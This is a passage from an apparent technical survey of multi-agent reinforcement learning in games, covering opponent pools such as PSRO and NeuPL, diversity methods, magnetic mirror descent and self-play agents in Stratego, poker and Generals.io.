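The researchers then held back 50 of the policies as new opponents and used the other 450 as a library of possible responses. They knew how each library policy performed against every other. To predict how well a response would do against a new opponent, they averaged its results against the library policies, giving more weight to those whose embeddings resembled the new opponent's. The agent then used the response with the highest predicted result.

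| How the agent chose its response | Liar's Dice | Leduc poker |
|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.006 | −0.221 |
| The response with the best average over the library | 0.343 | 0.923 |
| Prediction from embeddings | 0.351 | 0.935 |
| The best response in the library, chosen with hindsight | 0.538 | 1.899 |

Always using the response with the best average score requires no information about the opponent. Adapting to each opponent could have improved considerably on this baseline, but the embeddings captured almost none of the available gain. In Liar's Dice they added 0.008 out of a possible 0.195, or about 4%. In Leduc poker they added about 1%, which was not statistically significant.

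The problem seems to lie in the embeddings, whose training rewarded any difference that helped to tell policies apart, including habits that have little effect on who wins. Wang and colleagues tried to correct this afterwards by learning a new measure of similarity based on which policies had similar results. The new measure scored 0.347 in Liar's Dice, no better than the original. An older type of embedding, trained partly to imitate each policy's actions, was worse at recognition in the poker games but better at predicting a policy's results against a random player. It did not usefully improve the choice of responses either.

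These opponents were networks with random parameters, so the figures may not apply to skilled players. Wang and colleagues suggest training embeddings directly on results, so that two opponents count as similar if the same responses work against both. OPRE's weights $q$ similarly learn to group hidden situations by the reward the agent can expect.

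## Does training against more varied opponents help?

Training against more varied opponents often helps, but mainly when the extra opponents require different responses. In self-play, an agent faces only its training partners' current strategies, so it may see few kinds of position or cycle between strategies. One remedy is to keep old opponents and train against a mixture of them. The best-known method that does this is policy-space response oracles (PSRO). Lanctot and colleagues introduced it together with joint policy correlation, which measures how much reward agents lose when they play with agents they did not train with.

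### Building a pool of opponents

PSRO keeps a pool of policies for each player and repeats four steps:

1. Play the policies in the pool against one another and record the average results in a payoff table.
2. Use the table to compute a mixture, which gives each policy in the pool a probability.
3. Train a new policy against opponents drawn from that mixture, to approximate a best response.
4. Add the new policy to the pool.

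The opponents do not learn during step 3, so the new policy faces an ordinary single-agent problem.

Suppose the pool for rock-paper-scissors starts with "always rock", and step 2 uses the Nash equilibrium of the payoff table.

| Round | Pool | Mixture | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Always rock | Paper |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Nothing earns more than 0 |

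In round 2, rock gets no probability because paper beats it. But rock stays in the pool and becomes useful again in round 3, once there are scissors to beat. An agent that responds only to its latest opponent would go back to rock and start the cycle again.

Several older methods are special cases of PSRO that differ only in the mixture of opponent policies they train against. Suppose the opponent's pool has three finished policies and a fourth that is still learning.

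| Method | Probabilities of the finished policies | Probability of the learning policy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Iterated best response | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| Fictitious play | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 |
| Double oracle (two players) | Nash equilibrium of the payoff table | 0 |

Fictitious play is slower than double oracle in the example. In round 2 it responds to an equal mix of rock and paper. Paper earns 0.5 against that mix and scissors earns 0, so fictitious play adds a second copy of paper. Scissors does not earn as much as paper until round 3, when their payoffs are equal.

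Double oracle has a different weakness, in that a new policy gets no practice against old policies that have zero probability in the equilibrium. Lanctot and colleagues therefore reserve a share $\gamma$ of the probability and divide it equally among all the policies in the pool. With four policies and $\gamma = 0.4$, each policy has a probability of at least 0.1.

The payoff table can become very large. With ten policies for each of four players, it covers 10⁴ = 10,000 combinations. Each new policy may also have to relearn the basics of the game. Lanctot's team therefore built a parallel version with a fixed number of levels. Level 0 plays at random. The higher levels all train at the same time, each against a mixture of policies from levels up to its own. They use slightly outdated copies of one another and estimate the mixtures during play, so they do not need the full table.

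### Results in laser tag and poker

In laser tag, independent learners lost between a third and nearly three quarters of their reward when they played opponents they had not trained against. The parallel version of PSRO, with ten levels, reduced these losses to between 5.5% and 15.0%.

| Map | Parallel PSRO with training partners | Parallel PSRO with strangers | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% |
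| Middle | 27.00 | 23.45 | 8.2% |
| Largest | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% |

(The means for the middle map actually give 13.1%, so at least one of its published figures must be wrong.)

The agents also earned more than independent learners when paired with partners they had not trained with, nearly three times as much on the largest map. But the method lowered rewards in games where independent learners already lost little with unfamiliar partners. In pathfind, agents playing with their training partners earned 90.15, compared with 108.73 for independent learners.

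Most of the benefit came from the first few levels. On the largest map, the loss was 24.6% with three levels, 15.6% with five and 15.0% with ten. The agents in the table drew from their mixture of policies during the test. When they used only their highest-level policy, the losses rose to 14.7% and 27% on the two smaller maps but fell to 11.8% on the largest. All the unseen opponents came from other runs of the same method, so these results are weak evidence about play with people or scripted bots.

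In Leduc poker, PSRO beat weak players by more than neural fictitious self-play did but ended up more exploitable. The weak players were a random player and two versions of a program that had run an equilibrium-finding algorithm for 500 steps. PSRO probably beat them by more because its policies had trained specifically to punish flawed opponents. Both versions of PSRO improved faster than neural fictitious self-play at first, then levelled off. Lanctot and colleagues think this is because PSRO picks one complete policy at the start of a game, whereas neural fictitious self-play learns an average for each decision and can be more precise late in a hand. PSRO also did badly in the 2026 comparison by Rudolph and colleagues, which ranked algorithms by exploitability.

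### Larger populations

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level in the video game StarCraft II in 2019, used a practical variation of PSRO with a much larger pool. Its league included exploiters, agents trained to find weaknesses in the main agents. Exploiters did not need to be good all-round players, because their purpose was to give the main agents practice against attacks they could not yet handle. The league grew to nearly a thousand agents, according to *NeuPL* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2022).

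Training so many networks separately takes a lot of computation, so Liu and colleagues put a whole population into one network. The network receives an extra input, a list of probabilities describing the mixture of opponents to beat, and changing this list changes the policy. All the policies continue to train together and share what they learn about moving around and remembering past observations.

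In Running With Scissors, the population started from a policy that favoured rock. Early in training, the first three policies became a rock collector, a paper collector and a scissors collector. The fourth learned to watch its opponent and collect the item that countered the opponent's choice, which beat mixtures of the first three. The fifth then learned to deceive the fourth. These last two strategies emerged because the population already contained players they worked against.

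Larger populations were harder to exploit, but allowing more than eight policies made little difference. The number of distinct policies levelled off at 12 even when the network had room for more. Liu and colleagues suggest that reliable counters become hard to find after that point.

A strong pool of opponents can also be too difficult for a beginner to learn from. When trained against fixed mixtures of policies from the *NeuPL* population, an agent starting from scratch could learn to beat a mixture of the first two, but failed against mixtures of the first four or seven. Agents that reused the population's perception and memory layers succeeded.

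The *NeuPL* population also beat populations of eight policies trained by PSRO, even when PSRO had twice as much training. The score is calculated as if each side chose the best mixture of its policies, given how they perform against the other side's policies, so it measures whether a population contains good responses more than whether an agent can pick the right one against an unfamiliar opponent.

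In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021), McKee, Leibo and colleagues trained groups of one, two, four and eight agents on four games, varying only the size of the group. They measured diversity by estimating how likely two random members of a group were to choose different actions in the same situation. Larger groups were more diverse in all four games, although nothing in the training rewarded the agents for being different.

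The extra diversity improved cross-play results in only two of the games, Overcooked and Capture the Flag. In Capture the Flag, where the researchers also trained groups of 16, the Elo rating rose with the size of the group:

| Agents trained together | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 751 | 936 | 1,042 | 1,123 | 1,145 |

Under the Elo formula, the rating gap between one agent and two corresponds to winning about 74% of games, and the gap between eight and 16 to about 53%. In the other two games, about harvesting apples and avoiding collisions, agents trained alone did as well as agents from groups of eight. One possible reason is that different actions can have the same effect, such as taking two routes to the same place, so the measured diversity may not have changed what an agent needed to do.

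*PopGen* (2026), which presents a way to generate partners for cooperative play, also reports large gains from a small population. In Overcooked, adding a fourth training partner raised the agent's performance with new partners by 34%. Pushing harder for diversity tended to make the training partners play worse.

### Opponents with different levels of skill

Agents that learn together improve at roughly the same pace, so a skilled agent may rarely practise with a beginner. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *RPM*, addressed this with a "ranked policy memory". During training, the method saves copies of the agents' policies and groups them into ranks by the reward they earned. In some episodes, it replaces every player's policy with a saved one by picking a rank at random and then a policy from that rank.

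Ranking matters because most of the saved policies may be about equally good. If 90 of 100 saved policies are beginners in the lowest of ten ranks, choosing a policy at random produces a beginner 90% of the time. Choosing a rank at random first, then a policy within it, reduces that to 10%.

The researchers trained agents on six Melting Pot games and tested them on one scenario from each. On average, the method improved on MAPPO, the standard algorithm it was built on, by 402%. The published version of the paper, by Qiu et al. (2023), reports a gain of up to 818%. Such percentages can be misleading, because even a small improvement on a score close to zero is a huge percentage gain.

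The comparison with random sampling is more informative:

| Scenario | Ranked sampling | Random sampling | Ranked, with three wider ranges of reward per rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Coordination | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.40, 0.42, 0.36 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 10.56 | 9.78 | 10.0, 6.35, 4.24 |

Ranking more than tripled the score in Pure Coordination but made little difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two of the wider settings did worse than random sampling. Qiu and colleagues say that finding a good setting takes several attempts. A developer without access to the test opponents would have to find one another way.

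Reward is also only a rough guide to how a policy plays, since two policies can earn the same amount in very different ways. In *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue that a fixed library of policies leaves an agent poorly prepared for teammates who often change strategy. Their agent trains with a varied pool, but it also looks up records of how other players behaved and uses them to adjust its policy network. It did better than earlier methods in StarCraft battles, Overcooked and Melting Pot. Since it combines a varied pool with opponent modelling, the overall result does not show how much the pool contributed.

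Poker researchers can rank opponents by exploitability instead of reward. *StratFormer* trains against 50 opponents spaced evenly in exploitability from 0.15 to 1.26, and against an equilibrium player in a tenth of the training batches.

The balance between strong and weak opponents can also matter. *MAGE* (2026) describes a language-model agent that learned tic-tac-toe, a game without hidden information. The agent succeeded in 67.2% of games when half its training was against a search program and half against random or patterned players, but in 57.8% when patterned players made up more of the mix. Another agent, trained against a single fixed opponent, did slightly better against a weak version of the search program but took longer to reach a perfect success rate against a stronger one.

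Training against varied opponents can work better than training against the test opponent itself. In *StarCraft+* (2025), agents that had trained against a mixture of learned policies usually did better against the game's built-in bot than agents that had trained against the bot. The exception was a scenario in which training against the bot produced a 100% win rate.

### Opponents that require different responses

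A new opponent adds useful variety if it exposes a weakness that the existing pool cannot cover. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, measure this with population exploitability, the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the pool can achieve. For a symmetric game and a pool $\Pi^r$, it is

$$\min_{\sigma \in \Delta(\Pi^r)} \max_{\pi} U(\pi, \sigma),$$

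where $\sigma$ is a mixture of the pool and $\pi$ can be any policy in the game. In rock-paper-scissors, a pool containing only rock scores 1. Adding paper lowers the score to 1/3, because playing rock a third of the time and paper the rest loses at most 1/3 per round. A second copy of paper changes nothing, while adding scissors lowers the score to 0.

Standard PSRO does not check this before it adds a policy. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any rule that chooses the mixture from the pool's own payoff table, and any number $N$, there is a game with $N$ strategies in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. In some games with 100 strategies, PSRO with such a rule takes at least 99 rounds, while a rule with information from outside the pool could finish in three.

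Their alternative, Global PSRO, trains responses to several mixtures in each round and keeps the one that lowers the estimated population exploitability the most. They compared it with other methods in several games, including 13-card Goofspiel. The table shows the Goofspiel results after the same amount of play for each method.

| Method | Estimated population exploitability |
|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.046 |
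| *NeuPL*, equilibrium mixture | 0.142 |
| PSRO, equilibrium mixture | 0.193 |
| PSRO, equilibrium mixture, with a reward for being different | 0.211 |
| PSRO, equal mixture | 0.230 |
| PSRO, equal mixture, with a reward for being different | 0.149 |

Rewarding new policies for being different helped with an equal mixture but not with an equilibrium mixture. In smaller games, Zhang's team also picked among Global PSRO's candidates at random, which removed much of the method's advantage. Producing varied candidates was therefore not enough without a way to tell which ones would improve the pool. All these scores are worst-case, so they do not show how much the agents would win from ordinary new opponents.

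In cooperative games, training with a different partner does not always help. For example, two players might receive the same reward from a payoff table, where an agent chooses the row and a partner trained to find the agent's weaknesses chooses the column.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A partner that aims to minimise the agent's reward always chooses E. Nothing the agent does can raise its reward, so it doesn't learn. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) call this self-sabotage in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*. They require the partner's policy to be a best response to at least one policy the agent could play. This rules out E but allows D, which is the best response to B. If the agent always plays A, the partner now chooses D, and the agent can improve by playing B some of the time. It ends up choosing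 A and B equally often, which earns 0.5 with any partner that meets the requirement.

Their method, rational policy gradient, enforces this with an extra agent, called a manipulator, that is needed only during training. The adversarial partner trains only to maximise its own reward when playing with the manipulator. The manipulator learns to play in ways that will teach the partner a policy that works badly for the original agent, by calculating how its own behaviour will affect the partner's next learning step. In zero-sum games the requirement makes no difference, because a partner that minimises the agent's reward is already maximising its own.

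Sabotage can also make a population look diverse when it is not. One established method trains policies to do well with themselves and badly with one another, on the theory that policies that cannot work together must be different. In a small Overcooked kitchen, two such policies scored 240 with themselves and 1.25 with each other. They had learned to stand in front of the plate dispenser so that their partner could not serve soup. Policies trained with rational policy gradient scored 240 both with themselves and with each other, which suggests that this kitchen has hardly any incompatible strategies.

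Agents trained with the corrected method were more robust in kitchens where strategies do differ. In Forced Coordination, they scored almost perfectly with nearly every partner, including partners trained by other methods. Ordinary self-play agents trained with a small entropy bonus could not work with those trained with a larger bonus.

Even training with genuinely diverse partners did not protect agents from a well-chosen adversary. Lauffer and colleagues tested this in a game in which two players earn reward by collecting coins of the same colour without seeing each other's position. They froze each trained agent and searched for a partner with which it did badly but another agent did well.

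| How the agent trained | Reward in training | Reward with the adversarial partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| With a diverse partner, using rational policy gradient | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| With a partner that sought out this kind of weakness, using rational policy gradient | 0.93 | 0.84 |

Training against the same kind of adversary used in the test worked much better than training with a diverse partner. The agent trained against that adversary had an advantage because its training resembled the test, so the result does not show that it would resist other kinds of attack.

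### New teams and new opponents

Developers can vary the starting position instead of the opponent's policy. These two kinds of variety are easy to confuse in games where players bring their own teams. In *VGC-Bench*, Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied both in the official tournament format of Pokémon. Each player has a team of six creatures, picks four for the battle and controls two at a time. Players choose their moves simultaneously and can see most details of the opposing team, but not its exact statistics.

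The researchers trained agents on 1, 4, 16 or 64 teams, then played the best agent from each group against the others. The table shows the results against the agent trained on one team, first with that team and then with 72 teams that no agent had trained on.

| Teams in training | Win rate with the familiar team | Win rate with unseen teams |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30.1% | 59.5% |
| 16 | 26.0% | 62.5% |
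| 64 | 30.2% | 66.9% |

Training on more teams improved play with new ones but made the agents much weaker with the familiar team. This may be partly because an agent trained on 64 teams gets much less practice with each one unless it trains for longer. The new teams also partly resembled the training teams, with an average similarity of about 0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical.

McKee and colleagues found a similar trade-off with maps. In Capture the Flag, agents trained on one map were rated 258 on new maps, compared with 1,369 for agents trained on 10,000. On the original training map, agents trained on 100 maps did best. These agents all trained alone, so the improvement came from the maps, not from a larger group of opponents.

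To test whether agents could handle a new strategy, rather than a new team against a familiar kind of opponent, Angliss and colleagues trained an exploiter to beat each of their best agents, using the team that all of them knew. The exploiters learned to beat almost every agent nearly 100% of the time. The agent trained on one team did noticeably better than the others against an exploiter trained from scratch, but not against one that started by imitating human players. Training on more teams therefore did not protect agents against an opponent that looked for their weaknesses.

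Training against a greater variety of past opponents made little difference in this game. Among agents that first learned to imitate human players, self-play ranked ahead of fictitious play and double oracle with 1, 4 and 64 teams, while double oracle ranked first with 16. The differences between the three methods were negligible with 4 or more teams. Learning from human games first mattered more, and agents that did so generally beat those that learned only by playing one another.

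The one-team self-play agent also played five games against each of three people, who tried to exploit it. It won all five against an intermediate player, two against an advanced player, and at least one against a former regional champion. The strong players could adapt and beat it after enough games in a row.

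## When is self-play alone enough?

Keeping a pool of old opponents takes a lot of computing power. For about a decade, most researchers on hidden-information games thought they needed a pool or some other special method because they expected self-play alone to fail. When players hide information or move at the same time, best responses tend to run in cycles, and an agent that keeps switching to the current best response can finish training with the most exploitable policy possible. According to MIT News, the field had long assumed that algorithms grounded in game theory would clearly outperform general-purpose ones in these games.

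Researchers therefore adapted older methods that provably converge to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. Fictitious play and double oracle respond to mixtures of past policies. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) shifts probability at each decision towards actions that would have earned more than the current policy, and its average policy over training approaches an equilibrium. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* explains that these methods are awkward to combine with neural networks because each round of fictitious play or double oracle requires a complete reinforcement learning run, and the most direct neural version of CFR gives the network very noisy training signals.

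The alternative is to keep self-play but reward the agent for staying random and limit how much each update can change its policy.

### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, combined these two changes in an algorithm called magnetic mirror descent. Each update replaces the current policy $\pi_t$ with

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{A\sim\pi}\,[q_t(A)] \;-\; \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) \;-\; \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t).$$

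The first term favours actions that do well against the current opponent, where $q_t(A)$ is the average result of action $A$. The second term penalises the new policy for differing from a "magnet" policy $\rho$, which usually picks every action equally often. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of this penalty. The third term penalises the new policy for differing from the current one, and a larger $\eta$ allows bigger steps. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which OPRE also uses to compare two sets of probabilities.

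With a finite set of actions, the solution gives each action $a$ the weight

$$w(a) = \Big(\pi_t(a)\;\rho(a)^{\alpha\eta}\,\exp\big(\eta\,q_t(a)\big)\Big)^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)},$$

and the new probabilities are these weights divided by their sum.

Suppose an agent learns rock-paper-scissors against itself with $\alpha = \eta = 1$, and starts by playing rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each. Against this policy, rock earns 0 on average, paper 0.4 and scissors −0.4. The magnet gives all three moves the same probability, so it scales every weight equally and we can leave it out. The exponent is 1/2, so the new weights are √0.6 = 0.775 for rock, √(0.2 × e^0.4) = 0.546 for paper and √(0.2 × e^−0.4) = 0.366 for scissors. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 46%, 32% and 22%.

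Setting $\alpha$ to 0 removes the magnet but keeps the limit on step size. The table shows the result from the same starting point.

| Updates | Rock, paper, scissors without the magnet | Rock, paper, scissors with the magnet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60%, 20%, 20% | 60%, 20%, 20% |
| 5 | 9%, 74%, 17% | 32%, 35%, 33% |
| 10 | 9%, 5%, 86% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 15 | 90%, 2%, 8% | 33%, 33%, 33% |

Without the magnet, the agent moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and each swing is larger than the last. A perfect opponent would win 0.4 per round against the starting policy and 0.82 against the policy after 15 updates. Limiting the size of each step is therefore not enough. Sokota and colleagues note that a closely related method without a magnet diverges or cycles at any step size.

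The magnet damps the cycle because the exponent $1/(1+\alpha\eta)$ reduces the differences between probabilities at every update. Sokota and colleagues prove that the policies converge if the steps are small enough relative to the pull, with $\eta \le \alpha/L^2$, where $L$ is the largest payoff in the game. Each update then divides the remaining distance, measured by KL, by at least $1+\alpha\eta$, which at least halves it in this example.

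The pull usually does some harm, because the policies end up away from equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors is an exception, since its equilibrium is the same as the magnet. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) gives a small game where the two differ. Two players each choose heads or tails, and player 1 wins one point from player 2 if both choose heads, two if both choose tails, and nothing if they differ. At equilibrium, both choose heads two thirds of the time, and player 1 wins 2/3 of a point on average. With a uniform magnet and $\alpha = 1$, player 1 chooses heads only 48% of the time, so an opponent can hold its average to 0.48. With $\alpha = 0.1$, player 1 chooses heads 64% of the time and is guaranteed an average of at least 0.64.

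Developers approach the true equilibrium by gradually weakening the pull toward the magnet or by letting the magnet slowly follow the policy. Sokota and colleagues' convergence proof does not cover neural networks that update each decision separately, so the support for using the method in large games comes from experiments.

### Seven algorithms in five games

Standard policy-gradient methods already do something similar. For example, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) usually includes a bonus for random play. It also limits the size of each update by removing the incentive to change an action's probability beyond a set ratio, such as 20% up or down. Rudolph and colleagues therefore suspected that PPO had done badly in earlier studies of hidden-information games because it was poorly tuned. Magnetic mirror descent had worked with a larger bonus for random play than researchers normally use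 for single-agent problems, and people who expected PPO to fail had little reason to search for better settings. Earlier studies also often judged agents by matches against one another, and these results are a confusing guide to tuning when agent A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

To test this, the researchers compared seven algorithms on Liar's Dice and the two versions each of Dark Hex and phantom tic-tac-toe, where they could calculate exploitability exactly. Three were general-purpose: magnetic mirror descent, PPO and its variant phasic policy gradient. The others were neural fictitious self-play, PSRO, a CFR-based method called ESCHER, and R-NaD, another regularised form of self-play.

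For each algorithm and game, they tried 50 combinations of settings with three random seeds each, then repeated the best five with ten new seeds so that a lucky run could not decide the result. The 7,000 training runs (5,250 in the first round and 1,750 in the second) took over 345,000 hours of processor time.

None of the four specialised methods outperformed the general-purpose ones, which performed about equally well. R-NaD and neural fictitious self-play came close in some games. PSRO found an equilibrium in classical Dark Hex with only some seeds, and did poorly in most of the other games. ESCHER was far behind in all five games.

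The researchers also played the trained agents against each other. The table shows the average result for magnetic mirror descent when each side moves first half the time, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1.

| Game | Against neural fictitious self-play | Against ESCHER | Against PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Dark Hex, classical | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Dark Hex, abrupt | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
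| Phantom tic-tac-toe, classical | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe, abrupt | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

The results for the other two general-purpose methods differ from these by at most 0.03. Dark Hex has no draws, so an average of 0.52 means winning 76% of games. Every agent faces opponents trained by a different method, and the researchers selected the agents by exploitability, not by their results against these opponents. The matches are therefore a fair test against unfamiliar opponents, though mostly weaker ones.

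Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have settled the question. Four of their five games are similar to one another. They tested only the original versions of neural fictitious self-play and PSRO, which have dozens of later variants. Each run stopped after 10 million steps, although preliminary experiments suggested that all the methods would have kept improving. The general-purpose methods also had an advantage, because their default randomness bonus came from earlier work on magnetic mirror descent. The study is good evidence that well-tuned self-play is hard to beat in games of this kind, but weaker evidence about how the competing methods would rank at their best.

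### Stratego against human experts

Low exploitability in a small game suggests that an agent will cope with unseen opponents in a large one, but only matches can test this. Stratego is a demanding case because each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways, and the opponent learns a piece's identity only when it fights.

DeepMind's DeepNash was the first agent to reach expert level at the full game of Stratego. It learned by self-play with R-NaD, which builds the magnet into the rewards. A player loses reward for choosing an action more often than the magnet would, and its opponent gains the same amount, so the game stays zero-sum. DeepMind (2022) explained that Stratego was too complex for the tree search used in other board games, so DeepNash chose its moves directly from its network.

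DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon in April 2022. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, which *Nature* published in September 2026, gives several reasons to discount this result. Most of the strong players had left Gravon by then. The remaining opponents did not know they were facing a bot, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses that only a bot would have. They also did not know that its strategy was fixed and that they could therefore safely repeat a trick that worked. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who tried it beat it.

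The *Nature* paper introduces Ataraxos, the agent that beat four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws. During the three-week match, Niemeijer could prepare between games and knew that Ataraxos would not adapt. He received a fixed fee plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Former world champion Vincent de Boer considered the fixed strategy a large handicap for Ataraxos. If the games had been independent, an evenly matched player would have won at least 15 of the 16 decisive games less than 0.03% of the time. Niemeijer was learning as he played, so the games were not independent, but this should have helped him. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship.

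Ataraxos trains by self-play, without human games or a pool of past opponents. One network arranges the pieces and another moves them. Training starts with a strong pull towards random play and large updates, then reduces both together. When the researchers weakened the pull too quickly, the agent improved fast at first but lost its randomness, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit. The agent stayed underdeveloped if they weakened it too slowly. Training the whole system cost less than $8,000, compared with the researchers' estimate of $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash.

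### Generals.io and fog-of-war chess

Straka and colleagues' Generals.io agent is a purer test of self-play, because it doesn't search during play. They trained it with PPO and a randomness bonus, always against its current self, and rewarded it only for winning. Over two months on the game's public ladder, where it faced human players of every level, it finished first in all ten weekly rankings.

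| Rating of human opponents | Games | Share won by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 158 | 69.6% |
| 90–99 | 330 | 79.7% |
| 80–89 | 235 | 84.3% |
| Below 80 | 346 | 88.4% |

Even this agent needed some help, because an untrained agent playing at random rarely captures the enemy base on a full-size map and so gets almost no useful reward. Straka and colleagues started training with the two bases two to six steps apart and increased the distance in stages, which makes it easier to learn strategies that take many steps.

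They also deployed a running average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand updates instead of the latest version. They argue that the average retains ways of dealing with opponents that the current version no longer meets. In three large training runs, the average was ahead of the latest version at every check after the first few thousand updates. Its mean lead was 65 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 59% of games between them. This fits the idea that networks lose skill against old opponents during self-play, but averaging may also just smooth out noise from individual updates. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

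Fog-of-war chess hides any square that a player's own pieces cannot reach. *General Search Techniques Without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) presents Obscuro, the first superhuman program for this game. Obscuro was significantly stronger than the best earlier program and human players, including the world's best. Zhang and Sandholm attribute this strength to new search techniques, so Obscuro is better evidence for search than for self-play training.

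### What search during play adds

An agent that searches can analyse the current position during play instead of relying only on what its network learned in training. A chess program looks ahead from the current board. In a game with hidden information, the agent has to look ahead from many possible states, whose probabilities depend on how the opponent plays.

Before each move, Ataraxos uses a "belief" network to generate possible identities for the opponent's hidden pieces. It tries each candidate move in these imagined positions, plays on for a limited number of moves with its own network controlling both sides, and averages its evaluations of the resulting positions. It then applies one magnetic mirror descent update to its policy for the current decision only, and picks its move from the updated policy. This update can be larger than a training update because it doesn't affect how the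 agent plays elsewhere.

The clearest comparison with human opponents comes from Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces per side. Without search, Ataraxos played 50 games against each of three leading players and beat all of them. Niemeijer came closest, with 21 wins, 26 losses and 3 draws. He then played another 50 games against the version with search, with 14 wins, 31 losses and 5 draws. If a draw counts as half a win, the agent scored 55% without search and 67% with it, even though Niemeijer had learned more about its style by the second series. With only 50 games in each series, a difference of this size could be due to chance.

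The belief network learned from Ataraxos's games against itself, so it estimates what Ataraxos would be hiding after a given sequence of moves, whoever the opponent is. The researchers randomly switched off parts of the network during training to help it handle positions that only very different players, such as humans, would reach. This may make its estimates more robust, but the network still doesn't learn how a particular person bluffs.

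Search can also make a sound policy exploitable, as the heads-or-tails game of Kubicek and colleagues shows. Player 2 secretly chooses heads or tails, and player 1 then guesses the choice, earning 1 for correctly guessing heads, 2 for correctly guessing tails and 0 for a wrong guess. Suppose player 1 searches on the assumption that player 2 chose heads with probability 2/3, as at equilibrium. Both guesses then earn an average of 2/3, so all policies look equally good and the search may return "always heads". That policy earns nothing against an opponent who always chooses tails.

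One safeguard, called resolving, drops the fixed assumption about the opponent. In the imagined game, the opponent can either enter the part being searched or accept the result it would get against the agent's original policy. The solution is never more exploitable than the original policy, but it can be too cautious. If player 1's original policy chooses heads half the time, resolving keeps that policy, although choosing heads two thirds of the time would guarantee a higher payoff.

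Another safeguard is to use the original policy as a fixed magnet. When all policies look equally good, the penalty for leaving the magnet breaks the tie in favour of staying. Kubicek and colleagues prove that if the original policy has exploitability $\epsilon$ and the search covers the whole game, the new policy's exploitability is at most

$$\epsilon + R\sqrt{\frac{4\epsilon}{\alpha}},$$

where $R$ is the largest payoff. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $R = \alpha = 1$, the limit is 0.21, so the guarantee is loose unless the original policy is already very good. Searching separately at each position can increase exploitability further.

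Ataraxos makes only one update per decision, which limits both the risk and the possible gain. Kubicek and colleagues make many updates. In Battleship, an agent that did this won more than 80% of games against an opponent without search. This result shows how much search adds to a given policy, but not how the agent would do against unfamiliar kinds of player.

### What a match against experts leaves untested

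Ataraxos scored 85% against Niemeijer, counting draws as half a win, but some other opponent might still beat it regularly. Stratego is far too large for anyone to calculate the agent's exploitability exactly.

In a match, one person searches for weaknesses with a limited number of attempts. If a certain blunder comes up in one game out of 50, the chance that it never appears in 20 games is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. Niemeijer could raise his chances of finding a weakness by steering games towards it, but only if he had thought of it. KataGo also looked unbeatable until researchers trained an adversary against a frozen copy. A similar attack on Ataraxos would be a much harder test than a match against another champion.

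Expert opponents also tend to avoid basic mistakes, so a match against them is a poor test of how well an agent punishes bad play. The Generals.io agent also played weaker players on the ladder, and lost 40 of 346 games to people rated below 80. Some losses are inevitable when both players have to guess, and without a best response to these players for comparison, we can't tell how many a better agent would have avoided. Ataraxos won between 97 and 99 of 100 games against each of five older Stratego bots, which leaves hardly any room for improvement.

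### Why self-play still fails elsewhere

Differences in training explain part of the apparent conflict between these successes and the earlier failures of self-play. In the Hanabi experiments of Forkel and colleagues, agents trained with a smaller randomness bonus failed with strangers, but those trained with a larger one played almost as well with strangers as with their training partners. An earlier Generals.io agent, trained on win or loss alone, became too aggressive and easy to exploit. Its developers solved this by adding rewards for intermediate goals, whereas Straka and colleagues succeeded without such rewards after much more training.

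Sometimes results on self-play differ because of how performance is measured. In Running With Scissors, an agent that keeps one of each item has zero exploitability, yet it would do about as badly against the specialists as the standard agents of Vezhnevets and colleagues. Those agents may also have been exploitable, but we cannot tell from their scores against the specialists.

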